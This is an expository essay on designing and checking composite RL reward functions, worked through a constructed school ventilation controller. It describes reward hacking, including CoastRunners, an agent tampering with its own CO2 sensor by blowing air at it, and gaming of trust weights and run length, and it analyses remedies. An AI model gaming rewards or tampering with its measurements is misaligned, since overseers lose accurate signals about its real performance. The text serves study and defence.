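# Reward functions built by hand from several sensor terms: how they go wrong and how to check them

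## Composite rewards and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what happened. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The designers write only the score, not instructions for carrying the mug, so a mistake in the score can lead the robot to learn the wrong behaviour.

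An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a map from each state of the world to a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over a run. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Because most tasks involve chance, training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

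Expected return ranks all policies from worst to best, and training favours higher-ranked policies even if a person watching would disagree with the ranking. As Knox and colleagues write, even a perfect optimiser is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

Most real tasks involve several things that matter. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The learning algorithm needs a single number, so designers measure each of these separately and combine the measurements into a composite reward, whose components are called terms. If they leave something out, the reward doesn't account for it. Without a fuel term, for example, two routes that differ only in fuel use score the same.

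That gives designers a reason to keep adding terms, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make a reward harder to tune, give the agent conflicting signals and obscure the main task. According to the same survey, driving systems typically combine their terms in the simplest way, as a weighted sum.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the weighted sum with an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000. A sum keeps the computation manageable, and if the value of something changes nonlinearly, the designer can put the curve inside its term. People can also interpret a sum. Shi and Knox point out that only the proportions of the weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

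### A ventilation controller for a school

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes rewards that combine energy, cost and comfort into one number. The ratio of the weights determines how much comfort the controller gives up to save energy.

Take a constructed example, which nobody has built: a controller that runs the ventilation and heating of a school. Every five minutes it receives the reward

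r = 0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − c/1600) + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − d/10) + 0.2 × 1.0 × (1 − e/20)

Here c is the amount by which carbon dioxide in the classroom air exceeds the outdoor level, in parts per million (ppm). People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high c indicates stale air. The variable d is the number of degrees the room is above or below 21 °C, and e is the electrical power the system draws, in kilowatts.

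Each term has the same four parts. The value weight is how much the outcome matters relative to the others (0.5 for air, 0.3 for temperature, 0.2 for power). The trust weight is how much the designers trust the sensor, from 0 to 1. They trust the carbon dioxide sensor least (0.6), the thermometer more (0.9), and the power meter fully (1.0). The formula divides each reading by its scaling range (1600 ppm, 10 degrees, 20 kW) to get a fraction, so that the three can be added. Less is better for all three quantities, so the formula uses the complement, 1 minus the fraction, which is largest when the reading is zero.

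Suppose the sensors read c = 800, d = 2 and e = 10.

| Term | Value weight × trust weight | Complement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 − 800/1600 = 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Temperature | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 | 0.216 |
| Power | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 1 − 10/20 = 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Reward | | | 0.466 |

The reward is highest, at 0.77, when all three readings are zero. An eight-hour day has 96 five-minute steps, so a controller that kept the readings at the values in the table all day would get an undiscounted return of about 44.7.

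Suppose the controller now speeds up the fans, so that c falls to 600 and e rises to 14 while the temperature stays the same. The contributions become 0.1875, 0.216 and 0.06. Their sum is 0.4635, slightly less than before, so between these two states training favours the stuffier room. Perhaps the school would agree that lowering carbon dioxide by 200 ppm does not justify using another 4 kW. But quite possibly nobody there considered the question, and the answer resulted from six constants that somebody chose for other reasons.

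Published systems use similar rewards. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes an office controller that also acts every five minutes, with a reward that subtracts discomfort, power use and changes in fan setting. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) adds up terms for comfort, cost and carbon emissions, each on a scale from −1 to 0, with weights that represent the operator's preferences. In *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for building controllers, the reward divides its temperature and energy terms by constants that depend on the type of building and on how well a baseline policy performs, because a term's scale affects how much it counts. The school's reward also has a trust weight, which none of these three formulas contains, so evidence about the published systems may not apply to that part.

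### Proxies, and what happens to them under pressure

The school wants healthy, alert and comfortable pupils at an energy bill it can afford. This is its true objective, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. None of the three sensors measures it. Carbon dioxide, temperature and power are proxies, measurable quantities that the designers reward in its place.

Proxies are hard to avoid. The formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. The reward is misspecified where the approximation differs from the true reward function.

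A wrong reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent gains reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. The robot can earn that reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes, which is less work. It does not need to understand that closing its eyes is cheating.

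This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tended to collapse once monetary authorities used them for control. Amodei and colleagues apply the idea to the cleaning robot. A designer notices that the robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use was correlated with cleaning in the robot's past behavior, but training also explores other behavior, where the correlation may not hold.

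The same thing could happen at the school. Normally the fans mix the air, so the reading from the wall sensor roughly reflects what the pupils are breathing. But if the controller can steer each vent separately, it can point a gentle stream of fresh air at the sensor and leave the back row in stale air. With invented but plausible readings of c = 200 and e = 6, and d still at 2, the reward is 0.2625 + 0.216 + 0.14 = 0.6185. This is about a third higher than the 0.466 in the table, even though the air at the desks may well be worse.

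The best-known real case is in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after each hit, and it drove in a wide circle, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

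No sensor failed in CoastRunners, and the game added up the points correctly. Dharna and colleagues think the circling would probably never have appeared if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. If they are right, a designer cannot tell whether a reward is safe from its formula alone. The school's formula might be safe in a building with one fixed vent per room but exploitable in one where the vents move.

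A game-playing agent from 2016 is weak evidence about present systems. Dharna and colleagues present 26 more recent accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly written up from the researchers' own reports. Some involve large models trained on internet-scale data, and the paper argues that these models still show the old failures and can make them worse. A hand-picked collection of anecdotes can show that such failures still happen, but not how often.

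### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, too narrow a scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error that a designer can look for in a suspect reward, and explains them using examples from road traffic.

Misweighting means that the reward contains the right concerns in the wrong proportions. Their example is a traffic reward that counts commuting time and acceleration, which matters because of carbon emissions, but gives acceleration too little weight. At the school, suppose that staff and parents would gladly use the extra 4 kW to bring c down from 800 to 600. A value weight of 0.1 for power would reflect that preference, since the faster fans would earn 0.4335 and the slower ones 0.416. The actual weight of 0.2 reverses the order, and it is the only error, since the sensors are fine.

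In an ontological misspecification, the proxy and the true reward are meant to capture the same concept but use different quantities to measure it, as when a city judges congestion by average vehicle speed instead of average commuting time. The school measures comfort with a thermometer, but a pupil who sits under a vent at exactly 21 °C may still be cold from the draught, and no weight on d will make the reward reflect that. The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* instead uses an index that predicts the percentage of people dissatisfied with the thermal conditions. This is probably closer to what people mean by comfort, though it is still a prediction and not based on asking the occupants. CoastRunners is another example, because its reward used the score as a proxy for winning.

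The remaining kind of error is one of scope, where the reward measures the right thing over too small a part of the world. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Similarly, if the school's reward counts power only during lessons, the controller can run the heating and fans at full power at seven in the morning without penalty and start the first lesson with c and d close to zero. This improves the recorded rewards but raises the electricity bill.

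These kinds of error can overlap. The school's formula has no term for noise, so loud fans during an exam lower the reward only through the power they use. One could call this misweighting, with a weight of zero, but Pan and colleagues classify a similar omission, a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost, as ontological. The label matters little because the practical use of the scheme is to make the designer check the constants, the choice of measurements, and the places and hours measured as separate questions, since a problem with each needs a different repair.

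Not every misspecified reward leads to hacking. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies in simulated tasks, and for four of them, training on the proxy did not lower the true reward. A flaw does damage when the agent can reach a behaviour that exploits it.

All of this assumes that the sensor readings are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers the case where they are wrong, using the example of a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. Ordinary noise tends to average out over many readings, but an error tied to a particular place that the agent can seek out does not.

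### The designer's work in order

Shi and Knox note that even experts commonly arrive at their reward functions by trial and error. In their alternative, the designer lists the goals of the task before picking any sensors and asks why each goal matters, so that "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then looks for measurable stand-ins, chooses a small set that covers the goals without redundancy, and finds the weights by asking people which of two hypothetical outcomes they prefer.

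After that, the designer's work is roughly to decide how far to trust each sensor, reverse the quantities where less is better, put everything on a common scale, weight each term by how much it matters, and add the terms up. Before any training, the designer can work out the reward by hand for a few imagined situations, as with the two fan speeds above, and check whether people at the school would rank them the same way. During and after training, somebody has to watch a held-out measure of success, one that is never part of the reward, such as teachers' complaints about stuffy rooms.

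If the agent has found an exploit, the designer repairs a term or takes the requirement out of the reward. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes taking indoor air quality out of the reward. A hard constraint outside the agent then guarantees ventilation whatever policy the agent learns, and the trade-off has one fewer weight. Both changes alter the reward function, so the designer has to redo the hand calculations.

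## Turning sensor readings into reward: what a trust weight does

The school's designers gave the carbon dioxide sensor a trust weight of 0.6 because they doubt its readings. The value weight of 0.5 reflects how much fresh air matters to the pupils compared with warmth and electricity. The learning algorithm can't separate the two weights because the formula multiplies them. A value weight of 0.5 with a trust weight of 0.6 trains exactly the same controller as a value weight of 0.3 with full trust in the sensor.

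In the constructed example, the three products are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20, which add up to 0.77. Dividing each product by this total shows that the reward actually uses weights of 39, 35 and 26 per cent, instead of the 50, 30 and 20 per cent the school wrote down.

The trust weights also change how much extra carbon dioxide a saved kilowatt can offset in the reward. Saving one kilowatt adds 0.2/20 = 0.01 to the reward, and each extra ppm of carbon dioxide subtracts 0.30/1600 = 0.0001875, so one kilowatt saved offsets 53 ppm. Under the value weights alone, each ppm would subtract 0.5/1600 = 0.0003125, and a kilowatt saved would offset only 32 ppm.

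That is enough to change decisions. Running the fans faster lowered c from 800 to 600 for an extra 4 kW, but scored slightly lower than leaving the room stuffier, because it gained 0.0375 on air and lost 0.04 on power. Without the trust weight on the carbon dioxide sensor, it would gain 0.0625 on air and score clearly higher. Faster fans score higher only when the trust weight is above 0.64. So the controller may leave the room stuffy because of the designers' opinion of a sensor, even if everyone at the school agrees on the value weights.

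Trust weights have other odd consequences. If the school buys a better sensor and raises its trust weight to 1, the controller ventilates more, although the pupils need exactly as much air as before. If the old sensor deteriorates and somebody lowers its weight, the controller ventilates less, even though the air may be no better. If the designers distrusted all three sensors equally and gave each a weight of 0.1, the discount would have no effect, since only the proportions of the weights matter.

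It is also hard to name an ordinary fault that the discount repairs. Suppose the sensor's errors are random, average out to zero and do not depend on what the controller does. The carbon dioxide term is a straight line in c, so these errors cancel in the expected return, and the policies keep the order that a perfect sensor would give them. A sensor that always reads 150 ppm too high lowers every policy's return over a school day by the same amount, which changes nothing either. A sensor that registers only 80 per cent of every change does distort the exchange rate, but the cure is to divide its readings by 0.8, and a trust weight below 1 pushes in the wrong direction. (With a curved term, or readings that run off the end of the scale, noise and offsets can matter, but then the designer needs a correction for that particular curve.)

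The best argument for the trust weight is probably that it works as a cap. A wildly wrong carbon dioxide reading can contribute at most 0.30 to the reward instead of 0.5. But the weight also makes accurate readings count for less on every day when the school's sensor works.

### Estimating the quantity first

The alternative is to account for the sensor's reliability when estimating the carbon dioxide level, and leave the value weight unchanged. This needs a second source of information, usually another sensor.

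Suppose one sensor reads 1000 ppm above outdoor air, with a standard deviation of 100 ppm, and another reads 600 with a standard deviation of 50. Inverse-variance averaging weights each reading by 1 divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation. The weights are 1/10,000 and 1/2,500, so the steadier sensor counts four times as much:

estimate = 0.2 × 1000 + 0.8 × 600 = 680 ppm

The estimate has a standard deviation of about 45 ppm, slightly lower than that of the better sensor alone. If the errors are independent and neither sensor is biased, no other weighted average has a lower standard deviation. The reward then uses the 680 ppm estimate with the full value weight, so the air term is 0.5 × (1 − 680/1600) = 0.2875. Replacing a sensor now changes the precision of the estimate without changing how the reward weighs air against power.

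However, two working sensors with those standard deviations would differ by 400 ppm or more only about once in 3,000 readings, if their errors are normally distributed. More likely, one of them is faulty or they are measuring different air. The averaging formula gives 680 whatever the reason for the difference, so the designers have to check the disagreement separately.

Trust weights can also adapt to such disagreements without changing how important each place is. In *Adaptive Inter-Robot Trust for Robust Multi-Robot Sensor Coverage*, Pierson and Schwager consider a team of robots that spreads out to observe an area, for instance after an earthquake, when dust or cracks may have impaired some of the cameras. A function known to every robot gives the importance of each place, and a separate trust weight for each robot sets how much ground it covers. Each point is assigned to the robot for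 which the squared distance minus the trust weight is smallest. If two robots stand 2 units apart with equal weights, the border runs halfway between them. With weights of 1.0 and 0.2, the border moves to 1.2 units from the more trusted robot, which takes over some of its neighbour's ground.

The robots start without knowing whose camera is bad. Neighbours compare readings along their shared border, and a robot's trust weight rises when its readings are higher than its neighbour's and falls when they are lower. Pierson and Schwager prove that the differences between the weights settle at the differences between the sensors' actual health, and that the team ends up in positions that are locally as good as if it had known the right weights from the start. They tested this only in simulation, with ten robots. The weights reflect only how the sensors compare with each other, so a team whose lenses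 were all equally dusty would not adjust.

The update rule relies on bad sensors reading low, as a camera with a dusty lens might. A robot rewarded for holding territory could shine a lamp at the border to raise its reading and gain trust it did not deserve. The simulated robots had no reason to do this, but a robot trained with reinforcement learning does whenever a reading enters its reward.

### When the agent can reach the sensor

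Measurement tampering means changing a measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. For example, the school's controller can point a stream of fresh air at the wall sensor. Suppose this cuts the reading from 800 to 200, leaves the air at the desks unchanged, and uses 0.5 kW of fan power. At each step, the controller gains 600 × 0.0001875 = 0.1125 in reward from the lower reading and loses 0.005 for the fan power.

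Perhaps the designers chose a low trust weight because they suspected something like this. The trick stops increasing the total reward when 0.5 × t × 600/1600 falls below 0.005, that is, when the trust weight t is below 0.027. Real ventilation, at 200 ppm for 4 kW, stops increasing it when t is below 0.64. The trick yields 1,200 ppm per kilowatt, compared with 50 for real ventilation. Lowering t shrinks the term for both, so it removes the incentive to ventilate long before it removes the incentive to use the trick.

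Inverse-variance averaging does no better. It gives more weight to steadier sensors, which is reasonable unless something is holding a reading still. Suppose the controller blows outdoor air on the steadier of the two sensors, which then reads 200 while the other correctly reads 800. The estimate is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 800 = 320. If the designers recalculate the variances from recent readings, the error grows, because the constant stream of air makes that sensor even steadier. Its standard deviation falls to 20 ppm, its weight rises to 96 per cent, and the estimate drops to 223.

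Other ways of combining sensors resist this better. The table gives invented readings from three sensors in one classroom.

| Situation | Readings (ppm) | Mean | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed air | 800, 800, 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Fresh air blown at one sensor | 200, 800, 800 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Fresh air blown at two sensors | 200, 200, 800 | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| One sensor stuck at 1600 | 1600, 800, 800 | 1067 | 800 | 1600 |
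| One corner really is stuffy | 1400, 600, 600 | 867 | 600 | 1400 |

With the median, the controller has to tamper with two sensors before it gains anything. But the median ignores the stuffy corner in the last row, so a controller that can steer its vents may neglect a third of the room without losing reward. Taking the worst reading prevents this, and the controller would have to tamper with all three sensors, but a single broken sensor can then determine the air term. While that sensor is stuck at 1600, the air term is zero whatever the fans do, and the power term rewards switching them off.

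Another remedy is to put a sensor where the agent cannot blow air directly onto it, and the school could use the duct that carries air out of the room. The sensor would measure a mixture of air from the whole room, so it would react more slowly and would miss a stuffy corner. The designers would also have to stop fresh air from flowing straight from the supply vents into the duct, because that would reopen the loophole.

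The school could also compute the reward from a model of the room instead of a sensor reading. Once the carbon dioxide level is steady, its excess over the outdoor level equals the rate at which people breathe it out divided by the flow of outdoor air. If 30 pupils each breathe out 15 litres of carbon dioxide an hour and the system brings in about 560 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour, the model gives an excess of about 800 ppm. Pointing a vent at the wall sensor changes neither the breathing rate nor the flow of outdoor air, so it does not raise the reward.

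The model also has weaknesses, since it assumes mixed air and closed windows and needs that day's pupil count. If it infers airflow from fan speed, the controller can earn reward by running the fans against a closed damper, even though no air reaches the room. But an engineer can list and check these physical assumptions, and a large gap between the model's estimate and the sensor reading is a useful warning of a fault.

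Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes a general case for this approach. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Hibbard argues that if the function works on the agent's model of its environment, the agent can avoid "self-delusion", which means getting reward by corrupting its own observations. But he also expects future systems to learn models more complex than anything in a human mind, which will make it difficult to design in safeguards. The school can check its airflow calculation on paper, but it couldn't check a large learned model that way. An agent might be able to exploit an error in such a model as easily as it could exploit a sensor on a wall.

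### What is provable about corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) gives this problem a mathematical form. Every state of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The two may agree in most states, but when the shower short-circuits the house robot's sensor, the robot observes the maximum reward whatever the true reward is. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the situation from the start.

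Their first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each world with one in which good and bad states are swapped, but a different corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and behavior that does well in one does badly in the other. The robot's reward in the shower may be false, but the observed rewards are equally consistent with that reward being genuine and the reward for baking cakes being false. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to supply an assumption about where the errors can be.

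Everitt and colleagues next consider worlds in which the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most states have decent rewards, and at most two states are corrupt. Even under these fairly generous assumptions, an ordinary agent that maximises observed reward can come close to the worst possible regret, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. More surprisingly, the same is true of an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence about it. That agent settles on the observed value it thinks best indicates a high true reward, and if that value occurs in a corrupt state, nothing it observes will correct the mistake.

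When reward is computed from a model that learns about the room only through the wall sensor, the sensor's errors carry over into the model, however carefully the readings are treated as evidence. The airflow calculation helps because it uses other information.

Letting the agent learn about a state from somewhere else did help, in the theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent finds out the reward for standing in the shower only while it is there, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues let it receive information about one state while it is in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. If at least one of the places from which it can learn about a state is known to be safe, the agent can rely on the report from that place. Otherwise, if at most q places are corrupt, reports from more than 2q places are enough, because the correct ones form a majority. The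 median of three sensors tolerates one bad reading for the same reason. Under these conditions, the agent can learn the true reward in a finite expected time, and its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

In practice this could mean careful human evaluations that reach the agent in a laboratory where the designers have made sure its sensors work. Learning by watching a supervisor act is less secure, according to the paper, because the agent mostly learns about states close to the one it is in. For the school, the equivalent might be a caretaker who measures the air at the desks with a portable meter on randomly chosen days. This takes labour, and it helps only if the caretaker's measurements don't share the wall sensor's fault. The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is, but not the errors of a person who misjudges the same situation every time.

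If no second source is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest using a quantilising agent. It picks a state at random from all those with observed reward above some high threshold and stays there, rather than seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If corrupt states are rare and good states are common, it will probably land on a good one. When one state in a thousand is corrupt, their formula limits the average regret to about 6 per cent of the maximum.

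The paper tested the quantilising agent in a small grid with one, two or four tiles of real reward and one tile whose high reward was false. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, a standard learning algorithm got stuck on the false tile and spent nearly all its time there. A version that chose its actions more randomly also spent most of its time there, so randomness alone is not the remedy. The quantilising agent often stayed on a tile with real reward. But the method requires the agent to visit every state first, and the more general version, for tasks in which the agent cannot stay in one state, has to evaluate every possible policy. The paper describes that version as a theoretical device, unsuitable for practical use.

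The theory also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. At the school, the falsified reading may be both part of the controller's reward and its only information about the air. Everitt and colleagues leave that case open.

### Trust weights that change

A fixed trust weight discounts good and bad readings equally. More recent methods calculate the weight from data, so they can discount readings more where the evidence is weak. These methods use different signs of unreliability, and the choice of sign largely determines which kinds of error they can catch.

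*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models that score a large language model's answers during training. Its reward model rates each answer from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and adds up the weighted ratings. Each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−H/τ), where H is the entropy of that rule's ratings and τ is a constant, normally 2. Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are. It is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. A rule with ten equally common ratings has an entropy of about 2.3 and gets roughly a third of the weight of a rule with zero entropy.

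This choice is based on an observed correlation. On two collections of answers that people had compared in pairs, rules with more spread-out ratings agreed less often with the human choices (correlations of −0.84 and −0.96). An earlier version of the work, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method ranked 88.5 per cent of pairs correctly on a safety benchmark, against 85.5 per cent with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9 per cent, while accuracy on the other four barely changed.

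Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that learning weights from human choices would give almost no weight to rules with maximum entropy. But the proof assumes that such a rule is no better than guessing, which does not follow from its entropy. A rule that spread its scores evenly from 0 to 1 in perfect order of quality would have maximum entropy and make no mistakes. The correlation was found for these rules and the language models that rated them, so a designer would need to check it again for physical sensors.

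Low entropy is a poor sign of trustworthiness for a sensor that an agent can influence. For example, the wall sensor under its stream of fresh air would have very low entropy. Li and colleagues consider the extreme case of a rule that always gives the same score, and think it unlikely with a capable rater. A constant score does no harm by itself in a sum, because it adds the same amount to every answer. A rule that is almost constant but wrong on the few exceptions would be worse, because it would get a high weight and affect how answers compare only when it was wrong.

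ENCORE has the same problem as the school's formula. Its weights are based on how reliable the ratings are, but in the sum they also determine how much discrimination matters compared with privacy. If people find one of these harder to judge, it will count for less in the reward.

Disagreement is another possible sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimators of how much reward an action will eventually bring and collects reward ratings from three simulated human annotators. The agent then scores each action as

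score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ₁ is their standard deviation and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings. The experiments set λ to 2 and α and β to 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 10 and both standard deviations equal to 1 scores 10/3, or about 3.3, and loses to an action worth 4 on which everybody agrees. (This works only for positive estimates. Dividing a negative one moves it closer to zero and makes the doubtful action look better.)

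Singha tested the method in grid worlds with trap squares that paid a reward but harmed the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6 per cent less often. Three established methods that limit learning in other ways did no better than the standard agent. On the smallest grid, trap visits fell only from 16.2 to 13.5 when the agent measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them to discount rewards. Discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone cut visits to 4, and discounting by both cut them to nearly zero.

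These results are weaker than they look. Singha gave one simulated annotator much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere, so part of the warning signal was built in. The paper also reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return for its agent on the smallest grid, but its table lists 9.1 and −4.0, which are 13.1 apart. The approach also assumes, as the paper states, that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is greatest. Tampering at the school would break that assumption, because the stream of air gives the same false reading every time, and after some training the five estimators would all give it a similarly high reward.

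*HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) bases the weight on the agent's past behaviour. The agent has a reputation w, between 0 and 1, that multiplies its reward. When the reward is negative, the multiplier is 2 − w instead, so a bad reputation makes penalties larger. Breaking a norm lowers the reputation immediately, to zero if the breach is serious. Good behaviour restores it slowly, at a rate that depends on a constant α. Recovery from zero takes 4 steps when α is 10 and 45 steps when α is 0.1. The agent can observe its reputation, so it can learn how a breach will affect its later rewards.

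The speed of recovery can change which behaviour earns the higher return. In a small grid world where a social norm forbids walking on the lawn, the shortest route to the goal crosses the grass. When recovery took 4 steps, this route had a return of 86, compared with 67 for the route that avoided the lawn. The second route had the higher return only when recovery took 9 steps or more. Its return stayed at 67 throughout, so a designer can keep lowering α until the acceptable behaviour earns more than the alternative, without making the acceptable behaviour less rewarding.

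Varys and colleagues then trained a simulated driver to cross a busy junction. Hard rules covered speed limits and right of way, and the simulator replaced any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. A learned model of simulated human driving supplied softer norms about acceleration. The simulated humans took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. The agent took about 225 steps with α at 0.1 and about 200 with faster recovery. An agent with only the hard rules took 150 and accelerated aggressively. An agent with only the learned norms took about 160 and drove through the junction without stopping.

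For a composite reward, reputation has one clear advantage over the school's trust weights. It multiplies the whole reward, so a fall in reputation doesn't change the trade-off between air and power. It could also penalize tampering heavily. With α at 0.1 and five-minute steps, one serious breach would reduce the controller's reward for the next three and three-quarter hours, even if it behaved perfectly after the breach. But the school would first need a way to detect the breach, such as a persistent gap between the wall sensor and the airflow calculation. In the experiments of Varys and colleagues, the simulator provided an exact record of what the driver had done. A real controller's reputation would depend on another measurement, and the controller could then increase its reward by tampering with that measurement.

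## Quantities to be minimised: complement, penalty and reciprocal

The school's formula rewards low readings with the complement, 1 − x, where x is the reading divided by its scaling range. A designer could also use a penalty, −x, or a reciprocal such as 1/(1 + x), which equals 1 when x is zero and falls towards zero as x grows.

The complement, penalty and reciprocal all rank single readings in the same order, because each falls as x rises. But training maximises a total over many steps, and the three totals can rank the same two policies differently.

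### A constant and the length of a run

The complement pays exactly 1 more than the penalty at every step. Over a run of T steps, therefore,

complement return = penalty return + T

If every run has the same length T, the extra 1s add the same total to every policy's return, so the order of the policies doesn't change. This is also true with a discount factor γ, because the extra 1s then add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) for a run of T steps and 1/(1 − γ) for a run that never ends.

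The constants in the school's reward add up to 0.77 per step, or 73.92 over a day of 96 steps. As long as every day has 96 steps, dropping them doesn't change which controller training favours.

The proof fails if the agent's behaviour can end the run. Suppose a constructed reward has one term, and x is 0.3 at every step of a 100-step run. Suppose the controller can also drive the fans so hard that the motor's overload switch trips at step 20, and the simulator ends the run there.

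| Form | Run to step 100 | Fault at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, −0.3 a step | −30 | −6 |
| Complement, 0.7 a step | 70 | 14 |

With the penalty, tripping the switch scores 24 more than a full day's work, so training favours the fault. Tripping it scores 56 less with the complement, which is what the designers want here. But the controller would also lose 56 by shutting down when smoke entered the air intake, so it would learn to keep the fans running.

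Suppose the reward is b − x, where x is the quantity to be minimised and b is a constant. The agent receives zero reward after the run ends, so it does better by ending the run early whenever x would average more than b over the remaining steps. When b is 0, every step with x above 0 is worse than stopping, but no step is worse than stopping when b is 1 and x stays between 0 and 1. I doubt many designers consider how the constant affects the incentive to end the run when they choose 1 − x as the reward.

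Mixing the forms can accidentally determine whether continuing is better than stopping. Suppose the school keeps the complement for carbon dioxide but rewrites temperature and power as penalties. At the readings used earlier (c = 800, d = 2, e = 10), the reward for a step is now 0.150 − 0.054 − 0.100 = −0.004, compared with 0.466 under the original formula. Although the weights are the same, a typical step has gone from clearly better than stopping to slightly worse.

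The designers can avoid this by also scoring the steps that remain after a run ends early. If the fans are dead from step 20, the air gets worse, and x might be 0.6 for the remaining 80 steps. As a penalty, the run with the fault then scores −6 − 48 = −54, against −30 for the full run. As a complement, it scores 14 + 32 = 46, against 70. The fault now lowers the score by 24 in both forms. The shutdown for smoke still has to be handled separately, because none of the school's sensors measures smoke. An alarm that cuts the fans whatever the controller does would be safer than another reward term.

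### Agents that stayed too long or left too early

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, documented both problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The reward is learned rather than written by hand. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Both implicitly assign zero reward to the state after a run ends.

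The paper works through a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first and then repeat the expert's moves. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the move to the second state, 0.48 for reaching the goal and almost nothing for going back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is about 0.77 for the expert's path and 1.06 for the detour. The agent therefore gets more reward by looping back than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as one the expert never takes. This is called survival bias. The opposite is termination bias, where an agent with only negative rewards ends the run as soon as it can.

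Kostrikov and colleagues then fixed the discriminator at 0.5, so that every step gave the same positive reward, and trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. It reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. In a hand-built reward, too, some of the success that a designer credits to carefully chosen terms may come from a positive constant, and training with the constant alone would show how much.

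The constant hurt performance on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula, the agent failed completely despite 600 expert demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the algorithm also learned a reward for the state after the end of a run. A formula that can give both positive and negative rewards didn't avoid the problem either. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learned to end the run early instead of imitating the expert.

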